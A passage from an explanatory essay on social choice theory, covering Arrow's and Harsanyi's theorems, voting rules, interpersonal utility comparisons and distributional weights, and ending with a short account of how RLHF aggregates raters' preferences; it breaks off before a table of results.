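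Independence means that the rule's ranking of any two options must depend only on which of the two each person prefers. If all three people agree, the Pareto principle settles the ranking. Otherwise one person disagrees with the other two, and the rule must determine whether that person's preference prevails.

The rule must also treat every pair of options the same way. Suppose Ann wins when only she prefers P to Q. Suppose also that everyone prefers Q to R, and that Ben and Carl prefer R to P. The rule ranks P above Q because Ann wins, and Q above R because everyone agrees. It must then rank P above R, which only Ann prefers. Similar steps show that she also wins alone on every other pair. So the rule is determined by whether each person wins when the other two disagree with them, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules.

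- If nobody can win alone, the rule is majority voting, which goes in a circle over the £100.
- If only Ann can win alone, she also wins whenever somebody joins her, so she is a dictator.
- If both Ann and Ben can win alone, another set of rankings produces a circle. Let Ann's order be R, P, Q, Ben's Q, R, P and Carl's R, Q, P. Only Ann prefers P to Q, so P ranks above Q. Only Ben prefers Q to R, so Q ranks above R. But everybody prefers R to P.

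The same goes for any other pair of people who can win alone, so only the three dictatorships always produce a ranking. With six people there are more than two billion candidate rules, but D'Antoni gives a procedure that finds a circle for every rule except the dictatorships. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) extends the approach to people who are indifferent between some options.

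### Selfish and well-behaved preferences

This proof assumes that people can hold any ranking. Arrow noted that if everyone cares only about their own consumption, a rule only has to handle rankings of that kind. Correcting or excluding preferences might therefore avoid the proof's conclusion, since both reduce the range of rankings the rule has to handle.

This works up to a point when people are dividing a single good. Anyone who cares only about their own money ranks divisions of £100 by their own share, so only one combination of rankings is possible. A rule could favour proposals with a smaller gap between the largest and smallest shares. The gap is £50 for X, £60 for Y and £80 for Z, so X would come first and Z last, and nobody would be a dictator. But this rule uses the amounts of money, which are not in anybody's ranking. If a rule used only the rankings, it would find two people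 on one side and one on the other in every comparison, and it would have to rank all three proposals as tied to treat people equally.

In 1976 Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng proved versions of Arrow's theorem for one fixed set of individual rankings. They assumed that a rule must treat two pairs of options alike if the same people are on each side. Suppose a policy takes money from Peter and gives it to Paul. Peter opposes it and Paul supports it whichever of them is rich, so the rule cannot approve the transfer when Paul is starving and reject it when Paul is rich. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote of a similar case that one "need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement". His complaint seems fair, but it supports using more information than the rankings contain.

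With two goods, selfish people can disagree in many more ways. Suppose three households would each get six quiet nights a week and £10 under one plan, three nights and £30 under another, and one night and £60 under a third. A household that wants more of both could sensibly rank the plans in any order. Every combination of rankings is possible again, so the proof applies to these plans as it did to P, Q and R.

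Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, describe how economists have extended this argument. Wherever people might rank three options in any order, Arrow's proof shows that one person has control over those three. If another such set shares two options with the first, the same person must control both sets. In 1979 Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite used chains of overlapping sets to show that Arrow's other conditions conflict when people choose amounts of two or more public goods. They assumed that everyone wants more of each good, that preferences have no sudden jumps, and that people tend to like mixtures at least as much as extremes.

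Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton found the same for private goods when people care only about their own consumption and everyone is sure to get some of at least one good. Later work covered economies with a fixed stock of goods. Restricting preferences further can still avoid the theorem's conclusion, but another result in the survey implies that the restriction must exclude most of the variety in what people might want. Requiring preferences to be selfish, informed and consistent does not exclude nearly enough.

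People's rankings alone can be enough if society only has to choose an option, without ranking them all. Society could give everyone an equal share of all the goods, let them trade at market prices, and choose whatever allocation results. This method meets a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to choices, as long as the options are always all the possible divisions of some stock of private goods. But one of those conditions, which concerns consistency between choices from longer and shorter lists of options, never applies in this setting. The method also can't be used to decide which of two flight paths is better, because households can't trade their way from one to the other.

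### Options along a line

The Scottish economist Duncan Black found in 1948 that majority voting works when the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose an airport could allow 0, 20 or 40 flights a night. A resident ranks them 0, 20, 40, a pilot ranks them 40, 20, 0, and a shopkeeper ranks them 20, 40, 0. Twenty flights beats each alternative by two votes to one. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

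The three options for the £100 can't be arranged on a line that fits everyone's rankings. The middle option on such a line can't be anybody's last choice, but X is Carl's last choice, Y is Ben's and Z is Ann's. A choice of flight path could easily have the same problem, since people might care about noise at home, fuel, or how many others are under the route.

Discussion may help people see the options as lying along one line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that evidence from deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue before giving their opinions, is consistent with this. Informing people might therefore make circular majority preferences less common if it leads them to think about the same aspect of the problem, even if they still want very different things.

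### Dropping independence

Most familiar ways of voting on three or more options, including the Borda count, do not satisfy independence. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives three points to her first choice, two to her second and one to her third. Suppose five residents are choosing between a northern flight path, a southern one and one over the sea.

| | Three residents | Two residents | Points |
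|---|---|---|---|
| North | First | Third | (3 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 11 |
| South | Second | First | (3 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 12 |
| Sea | Third | Second | (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7 |

South wins, but if the airport removes the sea route, which came last, and gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, North wins by 8 to 7. An official who favours South would have a reason to keep the sea route on the list even though it has no chance of winning.

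The winner can also change when the list stays the same. If the two residents decide that the sea route is the worst, their order becomes South, North, Sea. North then has 13 points and South still has 12. This violates independence, because nobody has changed their mind about whether North or South is better.

Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. As Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) explains, he would let the social ranking of two options depend on which people rank a third option between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition and some others that almost all rules in use satisfy.

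On Maskin's view, the sea route matters in the table because two residents put it between South and North, which suggests that they see a big difference between the two. This is rather weak evidence, because adding two more sea routes almost identical to the first would move South and North further apart in those residents' rankings without making the residents care more about the difference.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens Arrow's independence condition differently and arrives at another method, Split Cycle, which resolves a circle of majorities by disregarding the narrowest ones. So relaxing the condition does not settle which rule to adopt. Neither Split Cycle nor the Borda count would help to divide the £100. Each proposal is somebody's first choice, somebody's second and somebody's third, so the Borda scores are equal, and all three majorities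 are equally narrow.

Marc Fleurbaey has a different reason for relaxing independence. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To know whether either envies the other, we need to know whether either would prefer the other's basket. But when we compare this division with one in which Bob gives Ann an apple and an orange, under independence we can't consider how they would feel about swapping baskets. A rule that meets the condition therefore can't favour divisions because they are free of envy.

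Fleurbaey would let a rule for ranking two options use information about which other options each person finds exactly as good as either one. Willingness to pay relies on the same kind of information.

### When moral advisers disagree

Some philosophers use idealised preferences to explain morality. On these ideal-adviser theories, one option is morally better than another because impartial, rational and well-informed people would prefer it. Roderick Firth, Peter Railton and Michael Smith have defended versions of this idea. Adler (2016) points out in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that unless all the advisers agree, such a theory needs a rule for combining their preferences, just as a government does.

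Smith thinks fully rational advisers would agree. For him, a rational desire is one whose justification other people could also recognize. If two advisers had the same information and reasoned equally well but wanted different things, neither could justify her desire to the other.

Adler replies that many philosophers and economists understand rationality as mere consistency. He imagines Sarah, an adviser who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes because equality fits the values she grew up with. Another adviser might favour lower taxes for a similar reason. Both seem coherent, and neither is selfish. Adler thinks it is reasonable to accept Smith's more demanding view of rationality, but also reasonable to reject it.

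If advisers can disagree in every possible way, these theories face Arrow's problem. Adler responds by giving up a complete ranking, so that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. This makes a rule possible, but if the rule treats the advisers equally and satisfies independence and suitable Pareto conditions, it must be the unanimity rule, under which one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser thinks so. If the advisers are idealised versions of everyone alive, as some of these theories suggest, one option cannot be better than another if even one adviser among eight billion prefers the second.

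Advisers would presumably agree about some things. Adler finds it hard to believe that any of them would prefer more torture to less, but easier to imagine them disagreeing about whether an injury is worse than a loss of liberty. Where disagreement is limited, majority voting might work. However, he assumes that the same pattern of preferences should give the same result whatever the options are. So if advisers could rank even one set of three options in any way, the unanimity rule must apply to every set of three.

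Adler finds independence plausible in morality. If a government is comparing a policy that makes people happier with one that makes them freer, it would be odd if which was better depended on whether the government was also considering a health policy. But he allows that someone might reject independence because the unanimity rule leaves so much unranked. That seems reasonable, though they would have to explain why moral facts would follow, say, the Borda count and not Split Cycle.

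A government that adopted the unanimity rule would be relying on the Pareto principle again and could not rank most real policies. It would gain little by calling the unranked options ties. If ties need not be transitive, A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that any rule that allows this and meets Arrow's other conditions gives some group joint control and each of its members a veto. If the rule also treats everyone equally, that group includes everyone, so each person has a veto.

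### Reasons to misreport

A rule also depends on people reporting their rankings honestly. Suppose the honest rankings are North, South, Sea for three of the five residents and South, North, Sea for the other two. Under the Borda count, North wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the two falsely puts North last, the routes tie. If both do, South wins by 12 to 11.

The other three might respond by falsely putting South last. North would then win with 11 points, but the sea route, which all five residents think is the worst, would get 10. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his method was meant for honest people.

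Other methods have the same weakness. In the 1970s Gibbard and Satterthwaite separately proved that if a rule always picks a single winner, accepts any combination of rankings and has at least three possible winners, then either one person is a dictator or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences.

This makes it harder to claim that any method reliably turns preferences into good decisions. A rule might work perfectly on people's true rankings and still do badly with the ones they submit. Hausman and McPherson defended the use of preferences as reliable evidence of what is good for people, but a ranking that a person has altered to defeat North is poor evidence of what is good for her. Correcting preferences can add to the temptation to misreport. A spiteful resident who knows that the analyst will exclude spite has a reason to say that she is worried about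 her sleep.

The theorem does not show that people will often lie. To gain by lying, a voter needs to know roughly how others will vote and work out her best response, which for some voting methods is very hard even for a computer. This is some comfort in a large election, but less so if we hope to rely on well-informed people who reason clearly, since they would be better at misreporting.

Single-peaked preferences help here too. Suppose the airport asks everyone for their favourite number of night flights and chooses the median, which is 20. A resident who wants none can't lower the median by exaggerating, because her answer is already below it. If she names a number above 20, she can only raise the median.

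### Does the theorem make social choice meaningless?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem undermines the idea of government by the will of the people. He thought that if every reasonable rule can fail, voting results do not reveal what the public wants.

That goes well beyond what Arrow proved. His theorem shows that no rule can meet all his conditions for every combination of rankings, but the people in a particular town may have rankings that cause no problem. If every combination were equally likely, circles would become more common as the numbers of voters and options grew, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

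The group can also still make many judgments when its majority preferences form a circle. A proposal to burn the £100 would lose unanimously to each of X, Y and Z. The group has trouble only in choosing among those three, and Riker is right that the result may then depend on who sets the order of voting.

The economist James Buchanan questioned why a society should have a consistent ranking, since it is not a person. Arrow answered that without one, the choice can depend on the path taken to reach it, as it does when the three vote on two proposals at a time. A group could avoid suspicion by fixing the order of the votes before anyone knows the proposals, or by drawing lots for it. Either method would be fair to everyone, but it would not make the winning division better than the others.

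The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects to the condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the 2000 American presidential election, the condition would have required the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, a third candidate. Nader was relevant in the ordinary sense, so a voting method would not be undemocratic merely because it took those views into account.

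Amartya Sen's conclusion was more limited than Riker's: rankings contain too little information for judging social welfare. The £100 example supports him. Changing from X to Y gives Ann £10 and Carl £40 and costs Ben £50, but their rankings show only that two people prefer Y and one prefers X, and would be the same if Ann gained only a penny.

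## Comparing the strength of different people's preferences

If rankings contain too little information, the analyst could ask how much each person gains or loses. Arrow deliberately ruled this out. *What is the general Welfare?* quotes him writing in 1951 that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result depends on this restriction. A rule that can use some interpersonal comparisons as well as rankings can meet Arrow's other conditions. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), Kevin Roberts, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers later worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows.

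One kind of comparison is between people's gains. If a pound does Ann, Ben and Carl the same amount of good, X, Y and Z tie, because each produces £100 of benefit. If Carl is much poorer, and a pound does him twice as much good as it does Ann or Ben, the totals are 100 for X, 140 for Y and 180 for Z, so Z is best. Another kind of comparison is between levels, or how well off people are relative to each other. If the three start out equally well off and the rule gives priority to the worst off, X comes first. Each proposal leaves somebody with nothing, so the ranking depends on the next-worst share, which is £50 under X, £40 under Y and £20 under Z. The two rules rank the proposals differently, but neither produces a cycle.

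Measuring each person's utility with gambles isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Arrow's conditions still conflict when everyone ranks gambles by expected utility.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities from assumptions that do not mention adding anything up. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three:

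1. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking does too.
3. If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, society ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, society ranks it higher.

Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of people's utilities, with every weight positive. Mori's sum has the same form as Harsanyi's, but it counts only what people want for themselves rather than everything they want.

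A coin toss shows why. Suppose one plan gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, another gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.5 for certain. Tossing a coin between the two unequal plans gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the compromise, and society must be too. Society's utility for the coin toss is the average of its utilities for the two unequal plans, so the compromise must have that same average utility, and its equality adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to every possible mixture, so society's utility must rise in a straight line with each person's, as it does in a weighted sum.

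The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to requiring society's preferences to follow expected utility theory. If Ann and Ben have equal weights, society is indifferent between the plan that favours Ann and the one that favours Ben. The theory then implies that society must also be indifferent between choosing Ann's plan and tossing a coin to choose between the two plans, but many people would think the coin toss fairer.

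The theorem still holds approximately when the Pareto principle is violated slightly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a decision maker who may assign an option more utility than one that everybody likes at least as much, but only up to a fixed limit. Her utility function then differs from some weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half that limit.

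However, Harsanyi's assumptions do not determine the weights. If each household in the flight-path case has a utility of 1 for quiet and 0 for noise, moving the aircraft changes society's utility by the richer household's weight minus the poorer one's, which could be positive or negative. Choosing different scales would not help, because doubling the numbers on one household's scale halves that household's weight.

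### Does the sum add up well-being?

Suppose Ann has a 50/50 chance of getting £10,000 or £40,000 a year, and would swap it for a certain £22,500 a year but no less. The gamble averages £25,000, so she would give up as much as £2,500 a year to avoid the risk. She acts as if her utility were the square root of her income. The square roots of £10,000 and £40,000 are 100 and 200, their average is 150, and 150 squared is 22,500. On this scale, going from £10,000 to £22,500 does her as much good as going from £22,500 to £40,000.

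But her well-being might instead rise in proportion to her money, and she might be cautious about it, ranking gambles by the average square root of her well-being. The step from £22,500 to £40,000 would then do her 40% more good than the step from £10,000 to £22,500. She would still make exactly the same choices between gambles, so no such choice could show which account is right.

Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had not justified utilitarianism. Harsanyi had shown that society must add up the numbers that describe people's choices between gambles, but those numbers need not measure well-being. Sen complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

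The difference can change which policy is best. Suppose Ben has the same attitude to risk as Ann. Under one plan she has £10,000 and he has £40,000, and under another they have £22,500 each. The square roots of their amounts add up to 300 under both plans, so the plans tie if Ann and Ben are given equal weight. But if well-being is proportional to money, the unequal plan produces more total well-being (50,000 against 45,000), and a traditional utilitarian would choose it.

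The philosopher John Broome and Matthew Adler reply by adding an assumption, the Bernoulli axiom, under which people are neither cautious nor adventurous about well-being itself. If Ann turns down a gamble with a higher average prize, she does so because each extra pound does her less good than the last. As Hammitt (2026) points out in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Broome makes the axiom part of what he means by a measure of well-being, whereas Adler uses it to conclude that judgments about differences in well-being and choices between gambles give the same scale. Even so, Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, calls the axiom much more contestable than Harsanyi realised. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse's version of the reply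 identified something he and Sen had missed, but still finds it inadequate.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi without assuming the axiom. They start with someone who already adds up well-being when there is no risk, and ask what happens if she extends her ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose she thinks that well-being is proportional to money. She is then indifferent between a plan that gives Ann £10,000 and Ben £40,000 and one that does the reverse, and she prefers either plan to £22,600 each. Under expected utility theory, she must also prefer a coin toss between the two unequal plans to £22,600 each. But Ann and Ben would both rather have the £22,600. She can avoid overruling them only by giving up expected utility theory or by accepting that the square root measures their well-being after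 all.

That is a strong argument against utilitarians who accept both the Pareto principle and expected utility theory. But a utilitarian who thinks Ann and Ben are too timid could still overrule them. Fleurbaey and Mongin also concede that their argument establishes a weighted sum but does not show that the weights must be equal.

Greaves offers a different defence, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one precise scale, so there was no earlier fact about whether Ann's second step was bigger than her first. On her view, Harsanyi proposed a way to make the idea of well-being exact rather than mismeasuring it. This makes the dispute largely about words, but the choice of scale still matters, because a government that adds up square roots will redistribute more than one that adds up pounds.

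### Four ways to value an extra pound

Distributional weights such as those in the British formula depend on how quickly the marginal utility of income falls as people get richer. Hammitt reviews four ways of estimating this rate and finds that each needs a strong assumption.

The simplest way to compare the strength of people's preferences is to choose a good other than money and assume that a little more of it benefits everyone equally. If a richer household would pay six times as much as a poorer one for another year of life expectancy, and the year is equally good for both, a pound must do six times as much good in the poorer household. Weighting pounds in this way is the same as adding up gains and losses in life years, so the moral justification for the weights rests entirely on the assumption that a year is worth the same to everyone.

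Another method is to ask people how satisfied they are, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, and see how the answers vary with income. Economists who do this must assume that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8, and that one person's point is worth the same as another's. It may also be unclear whether people are rating their lives at the moment or as a whole. Ng is more optimistic about comparing happiness. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he builds on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, which could serve as a common unit. Economists would still have to judge that one person's smallest noticeable increase matters as much as another's, even if some people notice finer differences.

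Economists also infer marginal utility from how people deal with risk. Hammitt calls this "logically flawed", because Ann's caution about money fits more than one account of her well-being. Inferring marginal utility from choices about saving has the same problem. Someone who saves in good years to spend in bad ones may do so because extra pounds do her less good when she has plenty, or because she prefers steady spending.

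The remaining method starts from income tax rates and assumes that politicians set them to maximise some social welfare function. But even if they did, the rates would reflect the social value of a pound to each person, which combines how much good the pound does them with how much priority the government gives them. A government that gave extra priority to the worse off might tax the rich heavily even if the marginal utility of money fell slowly.

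Some economists treat the marginal utility of income as a technical matter and leave only the question of priority to ethics. Hammitt disagrees, and concludes that people must choose weights by judgment, which evidence about life satisfaction, health or how people spend their time can inform but can't confirm or refute. If he is right, the British exponent of 1.3 is less like a measured statistic, such as the inflation rate, than it looks, and Viscusi's question about whose weights these are becomes harder to avoid. Someone who accepts the Bernoulli axiom can still use evidence from gambles to find out how quickly marginal utility falls for one person, but not to compare two people.

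To see why, suppose Bob would value Ann's gamble at the full £25,000, so that his utility is proportional to his money. There are at least two ways to put him and Ann on a common scale. One treats them as equally well off at both £10,000 and £40,000. Another, which Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber proposed in 2021, treats them as equally well off at a single point, such as the poverty line, and assumes an extra pound does them equal good there. If the poverty line is £10,000, the two methods give the following results.

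| Ann and Bob are equally well off at | Who is better off when both have £22,500 | Good that another £1 does Ann, compared with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 and £40,000 | Ann | The same |
| £10,000, where £1 also does them equal good | Bob | Two-thirds as much |

Their preferences are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from a judgment about when two people are equally well off. It also seems perverse to Hammitt that attitudes to risk should affect how a government ranks policies that involve no risk.

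Weights can depend on age as well as income. Hammitt expects them to be lower for older people than for younger people with the same income, partly because older people have less time left to enjoy extra money and poor health may limit what they can do with it. Some philosophers would go further and give older people less priority because they have already had a fair share of life. In a French survey of 2,000 people, about half would give a life-extending treatment to the younger of two patients who would gain equally from it. A third would give the two patients equal priority, and a fifth would choose the older one.

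The need for consistent rankings somewhat limits the choice of weights. Hammitt cites a 2024 proof by Itai Sher that weights based on whatever seems fair will produce circular rankings of policies, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, unless the weights fit a social welfare function that adds up some measure of each person's good.

### Imagining someone else's life

Harsanyi thought people make interpersonal comparisons by imagining themselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes, and asking which position they would prefer. Economists call these extended preferences. They rank whole lives, such as Ann's life under one plan and Ben's under another, whereas ordinary preferences rank only plans.

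Harsanyi used comparisons between people's utilities to argue for giving everyone equal weight. An impartial observer who had an equal chance of being anyone in society, and followed expected utility theory, would choose the plan with the highest average utility. Weymark (2013) explains in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* that Harsanyi regarded these comparisons as empirical claims, based on the principle that everyone's well-being depends in the same way on their biological and social characteristics.

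The argument requires all observers to have the same extended preferences. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds that Harsanyi did not defend this assumption properly. Without it, each observer ends up with her own utilitarian formula. Ann might think a life of noisy poverty is only a little worse than a quiet one, while Ben thinks it is dreadful. They would then give the poorer district's losses different weights.

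Adler thinks the problem starts earlier, when people try to imagine being somebody else. He imagines asking Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare. She could not have been born in either of their centuries and still be Sue Dean, so she would have to compare two impossible situations. Even when the comparison is possible, people may prefer one life for reasons unrelated to well-being. An observer who believes that wrongdoers deserve prison might prefer being a wrongdoer in prison to being one who escaped, though the prisoner is probably worse off.

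Adler would replace empathy with sympathy. To compare two possible lives for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would want if she cared only about Cleopatra. This does not work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because Sue cannot care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. Adler therefore asks her to judge directly which of them is better off. He accepts that this explains well-being partly in terms of people's judgments about well-being, but compares it with explaining red as the colour that looks red to normal observers.

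On this account, the comparison comes from a judgment about well-being, even though Adler calls it a preference. That seems more accurate than Harsanyi's version. A resident who is asked whether the poorer household would lose more than the richer one would gain is giving an opinion that could be wrong, rather than reporting what she wants.

When such opinions differ, Adler suggests the same kind of unanimity rule as for moral advisers, so some comparisons would have no answer.

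### Equivalent income

Fleurbaey has defended an alternative, which is to compare people by their equivalent income. The analyst chooses a reference condition, such as a quiet home, and asks what income in that condition each person would find as good as her actual situation. Suppose two neighbours live under a flight path on £20,000 a year each. One would pay £1,000 a year for quiet and the other doesn't mind the noise. Their equivalent incomes are £19,000 and £20,000, so the neighbour who minds the noise is worse off by this measure.

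This method needs only information about which situations each person finds equally good, the kind that Fleurbaey wanted to add to Arrow's framework. It doesn't require gambles, satisfaction scores or imagining another life. But the result depends on the reference condition. If the analyst had chosen life under the flight path as the reference, both neighbours would have an equivalent income of £20,000 and count as equally well off. Choosing quiet instead involves a moral judgment that people have some claim to quiet, which neither neighbour's preferences can settle.

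How to combine equivalent incomes is a separate judgment. In the original flight-path case, suppose each poorer household would pay £180 to avoid the noise. With quiet as the reference, moving the aircraft raises the richer household's equivalent income from £59,100 to £60,000 and lowers the poorer one's from £15,000 to £14,820. The total rises by £720, so a government that added equivalent incomes would move the aircraft, while one that gave priority to the lowest equivalent income would not.

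### Giving everyone the same range

Normalising utilities is probably the easiest way to set weights. The analyst scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, uses gambles to place the rest in between, and adds up each option's scores across people. Economists call this relative utilitarianism.

Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of it by relaxing Arrow's conditions. The first relaxes Arrow's unstated assumption that removing an option from the menu never changes how society ranks the rest, and takes the best and worst options from the current menu. The second relaxes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and takes the best and worst from everything that could happen in the setting, whether or not it is currently available.

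The economist David Pearce's example of five children shows how much this matters. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options on the menu, each child scores 1 for the one they prefer and 0 for the other, so the menu version is a majority vote and the extra toys win by 4 to 1. The setting version includes the possibility that any of the children might have died. Compared with that, losing one toy in 1,001 barely changes the four children's scores, and the cure wins easily.

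The setting version can also give a different result from cost-benefit analysis. One of Peitler and Schlag's examples compares a monopolist who can charge students $20 and adults $35 with one who must charge everyone $30.

| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' consumer surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' consumer surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
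| Students' average score | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' average score | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The scores compare each group's surplus with what it would get if the good were sold at cost, which is zero here. Total surplus is higher with a single price, but separate prices score better if there are as many students as adults. That advantage would shrink with fewer students, and if they were less than about 29% of customers, a single price would do better on both measures.

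Individual preferences determine where each option falls between 0 and 1, but they do not show that the distance from 0 to 1 is equally important for everyone. If the worst that could happen to Ben is a dull holiday and the worst that could happen to Ann is losing her home, treating those ranges as equal is unfair to Ann. Taking the range from a wider set of possibilities reduces this problem, as it does for the children, but somebody then has to decide what counts as possible. Harsanyi's theorem does not help to choose among normalisations, since his weighted sum is compatible with all of them.

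### Averaging people's own weights

Mori argues that people's preferences about how others fare should affect only the weights in a social sum, and he shows how these preferences could determine those weights. People already compare others' gains when they choose between charities or vote on policies that help some groups more than others.

Suppose Ann and Ben would each benefit from a different housing repair. Ann thinks hers matters four times as much as his. Their neighbour Carl thinks the repairs matter equally, and Ben thinks Ann's matters half as much as his own. In practice, a ratio of four means that Ann would be indifferent between Ben's repair for certain and a one-in-four chance of hers. Mori takes the geometric mean of the three ratios,

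(4 × 1 × ½)^(1/3) = 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26,

so society gives Ann's repair about 1.26 times the weight of Ben's.

An ordinary average would favour Ann or Ben depending on which way the comparison is made. The average of 4, 1 and ½ is about 1.83, which favours Ann. But if the ratios compare the value of Ben's repair with Ann's, they are ¼, 1 and 2, and their average is about 1.08, which favours Ben. The geometric mean avoids this, because reversing the comparison turns 1.26 into 1 ÷ 1.26. It also keeps comparisons consistent when more people are involved, because society's ratio for Ann and Ben, multiplied by its ratio for Ben and Carl, always equals its ratio for Ann and Carl.

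Mori proves that for three or more people, only this method meets three conditions. The first is that if everyone has the same preferences, society adopts them. The second is that it doesn't matter who holds which view. The third is that when a choice affects only some people, society considers only how everyone compares those people's interests. Relative utilitarianism fails the third condition, because normalising Ann's utility makes her influence on a choice between Ben and Carl depend on how much she cares about everyone else.

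He assumes that each person gives everyone else at least some positive weight and accepts their preferences about their own lives, which leaves out the spiteful household and the meddlesome neighbour. He admits that this is a strong assumption. Even with it, the method can overrule unanimous agreement. Suppose Ann gives all three people a weight of 1. Ben gives Ann and himself 1 but Carl only 1/8, and Carl gives Ann and himself 1 but Ben only 1/8. Society's weights are then 1 for Ann and ½ each for Ben and Carl. A change that costs Ann 21 units of utility and gives Ben and Carl 20 each has these values:

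- for Ann, −21 + 20 + 20 = +19
- for Ben, −21 + 20 + (20 ÷ 8) = +1.5
- for Carl, −21 + (20 ÷ 8) + 20 = +1.5
- for society, −21 + 10 + 10 = −1.

Society rejects the change even though all three want it, including Ann, who would pay for it. Ben and Carl's low opinion of each other's interests has reduced the weight given to both.

Of all these proposals, Mori's comes closest to getting weights from preferences alone, but it still depends on a judgment that everyone's view of everyone else should count equally. Mori recognises that society would then inherit people's prejudices about race, sex or class, and that someone with a large family and many friends would count for more than someone who lived alone. He suggests that courts and constitutions might protect people from such results. An analyst could instead remove the prejudiced weights before averaging, but would then need a moral view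 about which weights were prejudiced.

### Leaving some policies unranked

Governments could also accept that they will not agree on the weights, and rank one policy above another only when every reasonable set of weights gives that ranking. Sen argued that such partial rankings can be useful in practice. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, work out what form these rankings should take when people disagree about how much weight to give inequality. They assume that society approves anything that helps someone and harms nobody, and favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. Society then has a set of social welfare functions, each with a different aversion to inequality, and ranks one policy above another only if it scores higher on all of them.

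A person's own preferences may have gaps too. For example, she may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers Harsanyi's problem for people with such gaps. An economist can describe her preferences with several utility functions, and say that she prefers one option to another only when every function gives the first a higher value.

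In the flight path example, Freeman and Groom's range of exponents, from 1 to 1.5, gave sums between +£50 and −£247. A partial ranking would therefore leave the two routes unranked for a government that considered the whole range reasonable. If each poorer household needed £300 instead of £200 to accept the aircraft, the sums would run from −£150 to about −£530, and the government could conclude that the aircraft should stay without choosing an exponent. But that conclusion depends on excluding an exponent of zero, which weights every pound equally and gives +£600. To exclude it, someone has to judge that the unweighted sum is not a reasonable view, and that judgement can't be derived from Ann's and Ben's preferences.

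## Combining human preferences to train AI systems

Companies that build chatbots also combine people's preferences, often without choosing any weights. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. This alone doesn't make its answers useful, so developers train it further on people's judgments. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

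1. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to all the raters' choices. This is a second program, which gives any answer a single score.
3. They train the language model to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r and s, the chance that a rater picks the first is

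1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r − s)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. Because each answer has only one score, this method treats disagreement between raters as random error about a standard they all share.

### One score for everybody

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the airport should move the flight path. Answer A recommends moving it, answer B sets out the arguments on both sides, and answer C declines to discuss it. Fifty-five percent of raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45% rank them B, C, A because they think a chatbot shouldn't take sides. If raters compare each pair equally often, the results are as follows.

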